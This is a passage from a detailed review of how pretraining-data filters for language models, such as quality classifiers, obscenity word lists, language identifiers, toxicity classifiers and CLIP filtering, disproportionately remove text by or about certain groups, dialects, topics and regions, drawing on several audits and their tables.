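Each effect is modest, but they add up. Suppose one school has 2,000 students and is in a fully urban county where 60% of adults have degrees and homes cost $800,000. Another has 500 students and is in a county that is 80% rural, where 20% of adults have degrees and homes cost $200,000. The regression predicts that the first school will score about 11 points higher. If every article at the first school scored 0.36 and every article at the second scored 0.25, GPT-3's rule would keep 1.2% of the first school's articles and 0.65% of the second's. Real articles vary around their school's average, so these figures only illustrate how a steep rule can magnify a small difference.

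The regression explains only 14% of the variation between schools. It also can't show whether the filter scores rural students lower because they sound rural or because their newspapers have fewer editors. Subject mattered more than location. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, articles about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food, and articles about sports scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5.

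To see whether the scores tracked quality in any ordinary sense, Gururangan and colleagues compared them with three other standards:

- **Factual accuracy.** They scored 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from unreliable ones, and found no significant difference.
- **Exam grades.** Scores for 12,100 essays from an English proficiency test had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' grades. The essay question mattered far more, and essays about advertising scored highest.
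- **Literary prizes.** Pulitzer-winning poetry and drama scored below Pulitzer-winning nonfiction, and even below fan fiction.

These mismatches undermine the defence that the filter disfavours students from poorer places only because their writing is worse, since it can't reliably recognise good writing or accurate reporting elsewhere. They don't prove that the filter is bad at choosing training data, which was its purpose.

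### Ten filters and ten million websites

School newspapers are a narrow kind of text, and the GPT-3 filter is only one design. *AboutMe* tested ten filters on 10.3 million websites. It took each site's topic, location and type of owner from its "about" page, along with any social roles that individual owners claimed, such as "teacher" or "realtor". It then ran the filters on another page from the same site. Four filters were classifiers like GPT-3's with different reference texts, one measured perplexity under a model trained on Wikipedia, one was a set of rules, and four identified English.

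For the classifiers, one simulation kept only the 10% of pages with the highest scores, and another removed the 10% with the lowest. A filter whose scores were unrelated to social roles would keep about 10% of every group in the first simulation and remove about 10% in the second.

| Reference text | Kept most often | Removed most often |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit links | Correspondents (38%), game developers (37%) | Home inspectors (33%), realtors (24%) |
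| Reddit links | Game developers (43%), game designers (39%) | Home inspectors (31%), residential specialists (27%) |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Correspondents (32%), mayors (30%) | Quilters (25%), home inspectors (24%) |
| Wikipedia | Laureates (35%), sopranos (33%) | Wedding planners (21%), home inspectors (20%) |

The differences closely match the content of the reference texts. Reddit users link to a lot of writing about games and software, while Wikipedia has many articles on musicians and prizewinners. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations also scored lower on all five model-based quality filters, although the relationship was weak.

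The text a filter keeps depends on its method as well as its reference corpus. Church websites were among the five topics that the Wikipedia perplexity filter kept most often, but not among the top five for the Wikipedia classifier. Across topics, the two filters' scores had a rank correlation of only 0.38.

Every filter removed a larger share of organisations' pages than of individuals' pages, though the team had expected the opposite because organisations can afford editors. The rules, for example, removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals' pages. Part of the reason is that many organisations are shops, whose pages list products. But even within a topic, nearly all the filters removed organisations' pages more often, since these tended to be shorter and more repetitive. So the filters don't simply favour powerful institutions, and a small business that describes its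 services in a few lines can do worse than a hobbyist who writes long posts.

The quality classifiers' scores depended less on a page's location than on its topic. The rules removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia and 26% from Northern Europe. One of the English identifiers had a much larger gap, removing Eastern Asian pages 2.4 times as often as Northern European ones. Many of the Eastern Asian sites sell industrial equipment, but the identifiers also gave Asian pages lower scores than other pages on the same topics. There was no significant link between a country's scores and its national income.

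The study leaves out people who post only on forums or social media, because they have no "about" page. It also tests each filter alone, so it doesn't show what a full pipeline would do to the same pages.

### Filters as hidden mixers

A filter that scores some topics higher than others changes the domain mixture, even if no one chose to change it. To measure this, Wettig and colleagues used FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-fasttext to select the best 30 billion tokens from their 200-billion-token corpus. The table gives each category's share of the tokens.

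| Category | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 4.8% | 8.1% | 5.7% |
| Politics | 7.9% | 8.5% | 12.4% |
| Social life | 4.8% | 1.3% | 4.4% |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Personal "about" pages | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |
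| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |

Both filters raised religion's share of the data. Each kept about 15% of the tokens overall, so the changes in topic share imply that FineWeb-Edu kept roughly 25% of the text about religion but only 4% of the text about family, friends and relationships. FineWeb-Edu also cut the share of personal blogs by almost a third, while DCLM-fasttext raised it slightly. Switching from one filter to the other therefore changes how much of the data consists of people describing their own lives.

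FineWeb-Edu also quadrupled the share of encyclopedia-style articles, so some of the added religious text may again be written by people outside the religions it describes. Some of the text it removed was no loss to any tradition. Penedo and colleagues found that religious words in the unfiltered corpus often appeared in phrases such as "christian dating" and "jewish singles", and that these associations were weaker after filtering.

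Wettig and colleagues then tested how much of each filter's benefit comes from its mix of topics and formats. They trained models on data with the same topic and format shares that the filter produced, but chose the pages within each combination at random. The last column gives perplexity on ordinary web pages.

| Training data | Average test score | Share of the filter's gain | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
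| Unfiltered | 51.6% | | 12.1 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 54.2% | 100% | 14.7 |
| FineWeb-Edu's mixture, random pages | 53.8% | 84% | 12.9 |
| DCLM-fasttext | 55.1% | 100% | 14.0 |
| DCLM-fasttext's mixture, random pages | 52.8% | 35% | 12.5 |

Most of FineWeb-Edu's gain came from changing the subjects and formats in the data. DCLM-fasttext depended more on which pages it chose within them.

The perplexity figures are more relevant to whose writing survives. FineWeb-Edu's mixture of topics and formats produced 84% of the gain in test scores but only about 31% of the rise in perplexity. The rest of the rise came from choosing particular pages within each topic and format, which added only 0.4 points to the average score. By choosing pages this way, a filter could replace one group of writers with another without changing the topic shares. A developer who copied FineWeb-Edu's mixture and picked pages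 at random would have kept most of the benefit and stayed closer to ordinary web writing. These results come from models with a billion parameters, though, and on MMLU the mixture produced only 73% of the gain.

### What filtering achieves

Developers have good reason to filter, because much of the web is advertising, keyword lists and broken text, and a model trained on it learns less per token. FineWeb-Edu cut the share of spam and advertising pages in Wettig and colleagues' corpus from 2.2% to 0.5%, and DCLM-fasttext cut it to 1.4%. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports a manual check of the 25 pages ranked highest and lowest by each of several classifiers. The top pages were informative and well structured, and the bottom ones were poorly written or contained little information.

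Filtering for educational value also raises test scores substantially. Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens, and the filter raised accuracy on MMLU from 33% to 37% and on the science questions in ARC from 46% to 57%. A model trained on the filtered data reached about 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while one trained on the next-best open dataset needed 300 billion. A model that answers health or science questions correctly is more useful to everyone, including people whose writing the filter would reject.

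Despite these gains, the model trained on FineWeb-Edu was worse at predicting tweets in AAL, Reddit posts and general web pages, though better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and code. Penedo and colleagues chose the cut-off of 3 because it gave the best balance between results on tests of knowledge and on other tests such as HellaSwag.

Stricter filtering isn't always better, even for test scores. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) describes an experiment with a GPT-3-style filter at six levels of strictness. Each level was used to produce 40 gigabytes of training text for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. According to Gururangan and colleagues' summary, aggressive filtering made the models worse at later tasks.

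### Quality against diversity

One reason for this may be that the highest-scoring pages are similar to one another. In *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning*, Fan, Xian and colleagues (2026) found that the embeddings of FineWeb pages chosen by quality score were packed more tightly than those of the corpus as a whole. Selecting for diversity alone left few high-quality pages. Quality filters also selected longer documents than diversity methods did.

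They trained two kinds of model on each selection and averaged the scores on 12 tests. The larger model uses only part of its network for each token.

| Selection from FineWeb | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9% | 50.7% |
| SemDeDup | 43.8% | 50.0% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| Highest DCLM scores | 46.9% | 52.2% |
| Quality and diversity together | 48.1% | 52.6% |

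The quality filters' advantage shrank as training went on. SemDeDup alone did worse than no selection, which Fan and colleagues attribute to its removing good and bad pages at similar rates. However, Li and colleagues' more cautious version of semantic deduplication raised test scores when they applied it to pages that had already passed a quality filter.

The method in the last row looks for the set U of S documents that maximises

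$$f(U) = \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i \in U} q_i \;-\; (1-\lambda)\cdot\frac{1}{2S^2}\sum_{i \in U}\sum_{j \in U}\cos(i,j)$$

q is a document's quality score, and λ controls how much quality counts compared with diversity. Suppose a developer has to pick two of three documents about lending. Two are encyclopedia articles with quality scores of 0.9 and 0.8 and a similarity of 0.95. The third is a borrower's account of a payday loan, with a quality score of 0.7 and a similarity of 0.60 to each article. Based on quality alone, the developer would pick the two articles. With λ = 0.5, the pair of articles scores 0.18, while the better article paired with the borrower's account scores 0.20, so the developer would include the account. With λ = 0.9, the developer would pick the two articles again.

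Fan and colleagues gave each document a probability of selection, drew many sets, and raised the probabilities of documents in the sets that scored above average, because comparing every possible set would take far too long. They had first removed the lowest-quality 40% to 50% of pages, because otherwise selecting for diversity brought in very poor text. The final selection's mix of topics fell between those of FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu.

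A comparison by Li and colleagues also suggests that a model can score highly without a narrow corpus. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens from each of five corpora and averaged their scores on ten tests. For reference, raw Common Crawl had a topic entropy of 4.44 bits.

| Corpus | Topic entropy (bits) | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-CC | 4.38 | 45.7% |
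| DCLM | 4.31 | 46.3% |
| CuraWeb | 4.30 | 48.1% |
| Dolma 3, the Olmo 3 corpus | 4.09 | 45.3% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.73 | 44.3% |

FineWeb-Edu was the narrowest and had the lowest average. Its three largest topics made up 48.2% of its documents, compared with 26.5% for CuraWeb.

In all of this work, diversity means variety in embeddings or topics. A method that rewards this variety would probably include the borrower's account if its subject or vocabulary were unusual, but would probably do much less to include posts in AAL.

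### A separate threshold for each domain

A single cut-off keeps a larger share of some topics than others because some topics score higher. Suppose a developer keeps the highest-scoring 15% of a corpus that is half science and half family life. The cut-off might keep 27% of the science pages and 3% of the family pages. If the developer instead keeps the highest-scoring 15% of each topic, the corpus stays half science and half family life.

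Wettig and colleagues tried a version of this. They set a target share for each combination of topic and format, then took the highest-scoring pages in each until they reached it. This raised the average test score from 54.2% to 56.2% with FineWeb-Edu and from 55.1% to 56.1% with DCLM-fasttext. FineWeb-Edu alone had lowered accuracy on HellaSwag from 57.5% to 56.0%, but with separate thresholds it rose to 62.5%.

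The remedy improves scores, but whether it protects a group depends on the target shares. Wettig and colleagues chose theirs to do well on MMLU and HellaSwag. Their target for religion was 3.2%, less than half its share in FineWeb-Edu and below its 4.8% share of the unfiltered corpus, while social life got a target of 5.1% instead of 1.3%. A developer who wanted to keep the filter from changing topic shares could use the original shares as targets, but would probably lose some of the improvement in scores.

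Even then, religion could keep its share while personal testimony about it lost ground, if the classifier scores testimony below encyclopedic prose.

### Filters in the open corpora of 2026

Recent developers have moved away from applying one score with one cut-off, though they still depend on classifiers.

| Corpus | Source of the scores | Use of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | One quality classifier | Ranks pages within each topic and repeats the best |
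| CuraWeb | A small model imitating GPT-4o's ratings on nine scales | Removes weak pages, then samples by usefulness and diversity |
| FineWeb-Mask (Fan and colleagues) | FineWeb-Edu, DCLM and Wikipedia-reference scores combined | Selects for quality and diversity together |
| Beam | A classifier trained on several hundred thousand labelled pages | Sorts pages into 20 tiers and repeats the best |

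Scoring pages on several scales makes the judgment easier to inspect but doesn't remove it. At Meituan, Li and colleagues first dropped any page that scored badly on writing, coherence, completeness or safety. This barely affected pages about religion but removed an above-average share of pages from online communities. Most of the rejected pages had faults such as garbled text and broken sentences. The team then sampled from the remaining pages based partly on a separate usefulness score, which covered knowledge, education, helpfulness and reasoning.

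The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a different safeguard. Beam's developers chose pages for labelling that varied in topic, format and an earlier quality score, which gave the classifier examples of less common kinds of writing. They kept the top nine of their 20 tiers, or 45% of the web tokens, whereas FineWeb-Edu had kept about 9%. They kept this much because the full training run would be much longer than their tests and they wanted broader coverage.

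Keeping more tiers lets more kinds of writing into the data, but repetition still gives the highest-scoring pages more weight. In Olmo 3, the best pages can appear seven times. If a middle-tier page appears once, writers whose pages mostly land in that tier have a seventh as much influence per page as writers whose pages appear seven times.

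## Dialects and identities removed by language, toxicity and quality filters

Besides pages with low quality scores, developers remove pages that a program does not recognise as English and pages that contain obscene or hateful language. Some audits of these filters cover text written by a group, such as pages in AAL, and others cover text about a group, such as sentences that mention transgender people.

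Text written by members of a group is often not the same as text about that group. A transgender woman's blog about baking is text by a transgender person, but an audit that searches for identity terms would miss it. A newspaper report on a law about transgender athletes is text about transgender people, whoever wrote it. A filter that looks for sexual vocabulary is more likely to remove the report than the blog. If the filter removes the report, the model loses information about transgender people, though perhaps nothing that any of them wrote.

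### The C4 word list

The best-known case is C4, the partly cleaned web corpus on which Abbas and colleagues later tested SemDeDup. Its developers deleted every page that contained a word from a public list of obscene terms, originally compiled to keep them out of a search engine's suggestions. The list includes "sex", "porn" and a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues rebuilt C4 without its blocklist and compared the two versions. They identified dialects with a classifier from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016), which Blodgett, Green and O'Connor had trained on 60 million tweets matched to census data on race. The classifier gives each text a probability of being in African American, Hispanic-aligned, White-aligned or other English, and Dodge and colleagues used the most probable label.

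| Most probable label | Pages removed by the word list |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |

The gap is so large partly because a single listed word removes the whole page. If each word on a page has a chance q of being on the list, a page of L words survives with probability

$$P(\text{survives}) = (1-q)^L$$

If a filter removes every page that contains a listed word, and pages are 500 words long, one listed word in every 920 gives a removal rate of 42%, and one in every 7,800 gives 6.2%. These frequencies are only illustrative, because real listed words bunch together on some pages. But they show how a filter can remove nearly half of some speakers' text because of a word they use casually, perhaps once in two pages.

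Much of what the list removed was not obscene. Dodge and colleagues used k-means to sort 100,000 removed pages into 50 clusters. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Other clusters covered medicine, science, law and politics.

The list also removed text about some groups more than others. Among 22 kinds of identity term, mentions of sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed, ahead of racial and ethnic terms. Most of the pages in a small sample of removed text were the kind the developers meant to remove, but 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither sexual nor offensive. Several of these discussed same-sex marriage or dating. Dodge and colleagues recommend against filtering web data with word lists.

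### AAL in twelve corpora

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) applied the same dialect classifier to 12 open corpora, covering eight in full and large samples of the other four. The table gives the number of documents per million labelled AAL for some of these corpora.

| Corpus | Documents labelled AAL per million |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 1,800 |
| RefinedWeb | 1,200 |
| C4 without the word list | 1,100 |
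| C4 | 700 |
| FineWeb | 300 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 100 |
| RedPajama (first version) | 70 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 9 |

RedPajama-v2 is a lightly filtered collection that its makers intended others to filter further. Its figure of 0.18% is uncertain, with an interval from 0.09% to 0.27%, but even the lower bound is a hundred times the share in FineWeb-Edu.

Most of these corpora come from different crawls, so filtering is not the only difference between them. Two comparisons come closer to showing the same text before and after filtering. The counts for C4 imply that the word list removed 37% of the documents labelled AAL, near the 42% that Dodge and colleagues found. FineWeb-Edu is selected from FineWeb, and the share of documents labelled AAL fell from 0.03% to 0.0009%, so its filter kept these documents at about one-thirtieth of the average rate. That fits Penedo and colleagues' finding that a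 model trained on FineWeb-Edu was worse at predicting tweets in AAL.

Filtering can also change which features of the dialect remain. Deas and colleagues used another program to look for 17 grammatical features of AAL in the two versions of C4. Every feature was rarer after the word list was applied, but the most common one in the unfiltered version, leaving out "is" or "are" as in "he running", declined far more than others. Since AAL differs by region and class, the filter may have removed more of some speakers' writing than others'.

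### What the classifier labels as AAL

All of these figures depend on the classifier, which makes many mistakes. Deas and colleagues asked three native AAL speakers trained in linguistics to read 1,054 of the C4 texts it had labelled as AAL. The readers found features of AAL in fewer than half.

| Classifier's probability of AAL | Documents in C4 | Texts in which annotators found AAL |
|---|---|---|
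| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| 0.9 and above | 120 | 23.0% |

The classifier was wrong most often when it was most confident. Many of the texts it misclassified were lists of search terms and names of rappers such as Lil Wayne, which are full of words common in its training tweets.

The table also covers only about a fifth of the 280,604 C4 documents that the classifier labelled AAL. The rest got the label because AAL was the most likely of the four options, even though its probability was below 0.5, and the annotators checked none of these. The classifier can also miss AAL. It would probably give the White-aligned label to a long page in standard English with a few paragraphs of AAL, and might do the same with the Atlanta church's post, which is only partly in AAL. The share of AAL in these corpora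 could therefore be higher or lower than the published figures.

The thirtyfold drop in the share of documents labelled AAL between FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu isn't a reliable measure of how much AAL was lost. If most of the labelled documents are keyword lists, an educational filter could sharply reduce the labelled share by removing only those lists. The filter probably removed real AAL too, since it also cut personal blogs and forums.

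Annotators thought that native speakers were unlikely to have written 51% of the C4 texts they had confirmed as containing AAL. Most of these did not seem to have been written by a person. Others came from companies imitating AAL on social media (one told readers to "Ball out by clicking the link below"), or from forum users who exaggerated its features. In earlier work by some of the same team, annotators had the same doubts about only 21% of AAL texts that people had written. Of every 100 C4 documents that the classifier gave a probability above 0.5, about 42 contain AAL, and the 51% figure implies that about 20 read like the work of a native speaker.

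Song lyrics are another large source of AAL in C4. About 12% of the documents labelled AAL share a run of at least eight tokens with a hip-hop lyric. Lyrics are a real use of AAL, but few people talk to a chatbot, a doctor or a landlord in the style of a lyric.

A developer who kept more documents labelled AAL would add a lot of advertising, lyrics and imitation. A model trained on them could learn a less accurate version of how AAL speakers write, which is what the study's title refers to. The annotators also judged that 24.5% of the confirmed texts in C4 reinforced stereotypes and that 28.9% were inappropriate for a model to produce. Those two figures are weak, because the annotators agreed about stereotypes no more often than chance. Deas and colleagues also point out that African American users in one study preferred chatbots that answered in WME. That makes understanding AAL a stronger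 reason to include it in the data than producing it.

### Sixteen filters

Deas and colleagues also tested the filters. They took texts from RedPajama-v2 that the classifier gave at least a 0.8 probability of being AAL, and an equal number that it gave at least a 0.8 probability of being WME. They scored both sets with 16 filters, including an English identifier, a toxicity classifier, the FineWeb-Edu classifier, and methods that ask a language model to rate quality. Thirteen of the 16 gave the AAL texts a lower average score than the WME texts. Two of the three exceptions use Wikipedia as their example of good text.

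To compare filters with different scales, the team expressed each score x as its distance from the filter's mean, in standard deviations:

$$z = \frac{x - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

A lower average z makes removal more likely, by an amount that depends on the cut-off. Suppose scores in both sets follow a bell curve with the same spread, and the AAL average is 0.2 standard deviations lower.

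| Texts the cut-off keeps overall | AAL texts kept | WME texts kept | AAL rate relative to WME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88% | 92% | 0.96 |
| 50% | 46% | 54% | 0.85 |
| 10% | 8.4% | 11.9% | 0.70 |
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 0.59 |

The same difference in average scores does little harm under a lenient filter and serious harm under a strict one, so "thirteen of 16" shows the direction of the difference but not how much AAL any real pipeline removes.

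Labelling errors matter more here than in the counts. In C4, annotators confirmed only 23% to 31% of texts in this range of probabilities as AAL, and they did not check RedPajama-v2. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of its "AAL" set is not AAL, and a filter that scores lists of rappers' names below ordinary prose is working as intended. The AAL texts were also about a third shorter on average, which may have lowered their scores, since Gururangan and colleagues found that quality scores rise with length.

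A second experiment partly avoided the labelling problem by including transcripts of recorded conversations with AAL speakers. It also used hip-hop lyrics and tweets that the same classifier had picked out. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the transcripts above the other two sources, and 12 scored the tweets above the lyrics. This is mildly encouraging because the transcripts are the most natural AAL of the three. But crawlers can find few such transcripts online, and the experiment had no WME texts for comparison. Neither experiment compared scores for genuine AAL and standard English on the same subjects, which would settle how much the dialect itself lowers a page's score.

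### Language identification and other varieties of English

Older studies show more directly that English identifiers fail on AAL. In *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017), Blodgett and O'Connor report that a popular identifier classed two AAL tweets as Danish with more than 99.9% confidence. Their earlier study with Green found that, for all three systems tested, the share of tweets labelled non-English rose steadily with the probability that the tweets were AAL. Most of the rejected tweets they sampled and read were in English. A web page gives an identifier much more text than a tweet does, so errors this bad should be rarer in a crawl.

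How much a language filter removes also depends on its cut-off. C4 required its identifier to be at least 99% confident that a page was English, while RefinedWeb used a different identifier and required 65%. A strict cut-off is more likely to exclude people who mix languages. *AboutMe* found that regions whose pages got lower English scores also had more paragraphs in other languages. Some of those pages were multilingual, with a translation under the English or a switch partway through. In other cases, names of people, places and products had caused the identifier to make errors. A shopkeeper in Chennai who writes in English and adds a paragraph in Tamil is more likely to have the whole page removed than one in Leeds who writes only in English.

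The evidence on Indian and Nigerian English is indirect. *AboutMe* reports that its set of cleaning rules removed 30% of pages from Southern Asia, slightly more than from Northern Europe, but that figure groups India with its neighbours and does not separate the effect of dialect from that of subject matter.

Dodge and colleagues looked up where the pages in C4 were hosted. For every 10,000 pages hosted in the United States, there were 340 in India, 10 in the Philippines, 6 in Pakistan and 3 in Nigeria, although each of these countries has tens of millions of English speakers. Many sites rent servers abroad, so these countries' shares of the authors are surely higher. The counts cover only pages that are in C4, so they can't show whether the filters or the crawl left the rest out.

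The same limit applies to work on American and British English. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms and measured the American form's share of each pair's occurrences. For spelling, the American share was 73% in Wikipedia, 75% in C4, 77% in RefinedWeb and 87% in a corpus of books. For vocabulary, it was lower, from 61% to 75%. British conventions are also standard in schools and government in India, Nigeria and many other countries, so writers there share the disadvantage.

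To measure how much of a language variety survives filtering, someone first has to recognise it, which can be hard. *Language ID in the Wild* (2020) gives Nigerian Pidgin as an example. "Abeg, you fit help me?" is easy to tell from English, but in formal writing whole phrases are identical in both. A program searching the web for Pidgin therefore returns a lot of English.

The AAL classifier also mislabels other varieties as AAL. Annotators in *Data Caricatures* found a passage in Hawaiian Creole. One of the lyrics the study prints as an example from the AAL set includes "You go dey hear", which looks like Nigerian Pidgin.

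### Sentences that mention women and transgender people

Text about a group is easier to audit, because a program can search for names and identity terms. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) drew five samples of about 100,000 English pages each from Common Crawl. They found the names of people with entries in Wikidata, a public database, and used those entries to sort the people by gender and origin. Their "post-colonial" category covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. They then applied seven filters to the text that mentioned these people. The table shows the share of mentions that four of the filters removed.

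| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier used for Dolma | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia as reference | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier, Reddit links as reference | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The word list and the toxicity classifier removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men, while the quality classifiers removed mentions of men more often. Some of the removed mentions of women were in pornography, which the word list is meant to remove. "Pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, though it was not among the most common before filtering.

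Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering makes the underrepresentation of women worse. They set the quality classifiers aside because these do a poor job of removing harmful text; the one based on Wikipedia kept about nine in ten of the sentences that other filters had flagged. But removing text changes the composition of the training data whatever the reason for removing it. Western women account for 20.6% of mentions of Western people before filtering, and the word list alone lowers that to 20.3%. Adding the classifier based on Reddit links would raise it to about 24% if the two filters act independently, so in a pipeline with both, the quality classifier would change women's share far more than the word list.

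*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to transgender people and to the regions people come from. It tested four filters and three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs for unsafe content while people use it. The table gives the percentage of sentences each system flagged.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
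|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| Toxicity classifier used for Dolma | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 |
| Hatebase (list of slurs) | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| HateBERT (classifier) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Llama-Guard (guardrail) | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 |

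The paper concludes that all the filters and guardrails flag marginalised groups too often. The three guardrails do have higher flagging rates for transgender people and women. But among the filters, which shape the training data, only the C4 word list clearly shows this pattern, and the slur list has a lower rate for transgender people than for cisgender people.

According to the paper, these rates come from 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so they are not removal rates for ordinary web text. Using only flagged sentences can reverse a comparison between groups. Suppose there are 10,000 sentences about each of two groups. The word list flags 100 sentences about the first group and 80 about the second. A classifier flags another 100 about the first and another 20 about the second. Among flagged sentences, the list's rate is 50% for the first group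 and 80% for the second, although it flagged fewer sentences about the second group.

The paper's figures also don't quite fit its description of the set, in which every sentence has at least one flag. If that were so, the four filters' rates for a group would add up to at least 100%. For cisgender people they add up to 77%, so the set must include sentences that none of the filters flagged. It is still far from a random sample, since the same word list removed only 2% to 4% of mentions in the 2025 study.

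That study provides the baseline for women that this one lacks, and its result is in the same direction. There is no such baseline for transgender people. The word list probably removes text about them more often, since it does so for text about gay and lesbian people, but the size of the difference is unknown. The guardrails' rates may partly reflect the same selection. If three-quarters of the sentences about transgender people contain a word from a sexual word list, any system that checks for sexual content will flag many of them.

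The most extreme result was for sentences that mention Central America. The word list flagged 99.3% of them, and Llama-Guard flagged 95.9%, compared with 26.2% for other regions. The detailed results don't give a sample size for the region, but it must be at least 445 sentences, because smaller samples could not produce the percentages of 0.2 and 0.4 reported for two of the other filters.

The figure for Central America could still come from a handful of websites. When a word list flags nearly every mention of a region, the most likely explanation is many copies of similar text, such as adult advertisements that name a country. Stranisci and colleagues treated each sentence as independent when they calculated the uncertainty of these rates, although they had accounted for sentences from the same page when they measured agreement between systems. Counting the pages behind the figure would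 show whether it applies to Central America in general.

Two linguistics students also read 500 sentences and decided whether to remove each one. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that filters flagged and 91.3% of those that guardrails flagged. One sentence they would have kept, which the toxicity classifier had flagged, described how doctors scrape a wart to examine it.

That level of disagreement may not be typical of all flagged text, because the team deliberately oversampled sentences on which the systems disagreed, and these are harder to judge than plain abuse. The students agreed with each other 85% of the time, but similar advertisements for sex work got opposite verdicts. One reason for removing an advertisement was that it treated women as objects, while one reason for keeping another was that sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented. No filter setting satisfies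 both of these reasonable concerns.

### Exclusion amplification in captioned images

With captioned images, auditors can check both what the caption mentions and who is in the picture. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, studied DataComp, a benchmark for choosing image-text training data. A common step there is CLIP-filtering. OpenAI's CLIP model embeds each picture and its caption, and the developer keeps the pair if the cosine similarity between the two embeddings is high enough. The team applied this to 12.8 million pairs with a cut-off of 0.243, which kept 30% of them.

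Hong and colleagues ran commercial face-analysis software on 100,000 of the pictures, and it detected exactly one face in each of about 11,000 of them. There were 42.1% more male faces than female ones before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards. In other words, women's share of the faces fell from 41% to 38%. The filter kept pictures of men at 1.15 times the rate for women, a difference of 3.8 percentage points. Hong and colleagues use the term "exclusion amplification" for cases like this, where a group that is already underrepresented in the raw data also has a lower retention rate.

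Face software often misjudges gender, so the team repeated the test by matching the faces to a database of people who had stated their own gender and race. The filter kept 28% of the pictures matched to men and 25% of those matched to women, a smaller gap than in the first test but in the same direction. Girls and young women outnumbered boys and young men in the raw data and were more likely to pass the filter, while among older people, men were more likely to pass.

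Language had the largest effect. English captions made up 35.5% of a sample, and 48% of them passed the filter, compared with 30% of all pairs, so they would make up about 57% of the filtered data. This is expected, because OpenAI trained CLIP on English captions. But CLIP filtering is a poor way to choose data for a multilingual model, and the developers of at least one large multilingual collection used it.

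Captions that mention gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people also passed CLIP-filtering less often than captions with other identity terms. The C4 word list had a similar effect, but it screens for obscenity and CLIP-filtering does not. CLIP-filtering may remove more of these captions because it favors captions that name what is visible. "Bisexual" describes little that a picture can show, so even an accurate caption may score as a poor match.

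By contrast, 61% of captions that mention a woman or women passed, twice the overall rate, partly because such captions are in English. Someone who audited only the captions would have concluded that the filter favours women, but the faces in the pictures show the opposite.

Race does not follow the pattern of exclusion amplification. In the test with self-described faces, about two-thirds of the pictures matched white people, yet the filter kept pictures matched to Black and Latino people at higher rates and those matched to Asian people at the lowest rate. Because the matching relied on CLIP's embeddings, these figures measure how the filter treats faces that CLIP represents as similar, and they may not hold for the people actually in the pictures.

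## Political views and moral traditions in curated corpora

A program can search a corpus for names or dialect features, but finding political opinions requires interpreting each document's argument. Ceron and colleagues used language models to do this for four pretraining corpora. Only a few partial measurements exist for religious and moral traditions.

### Counting left and right

Ceron and colleagues randomly sampled 500,000 documents from Dolma 3, the main pretraining corpus for Olmo 3, and 200,000 each from Dolmino 3, RefinedWeb and the Pile. Dolmino 3 is the smaller, more heavily filtered corpus that Olmo 3 trained on next. RefinedWeb is the web corpus used to train the model Falcon2, and the Pile was used to train Pythia. The researchers excluded code and mathematics, then removed documents that a program did not identify as English.

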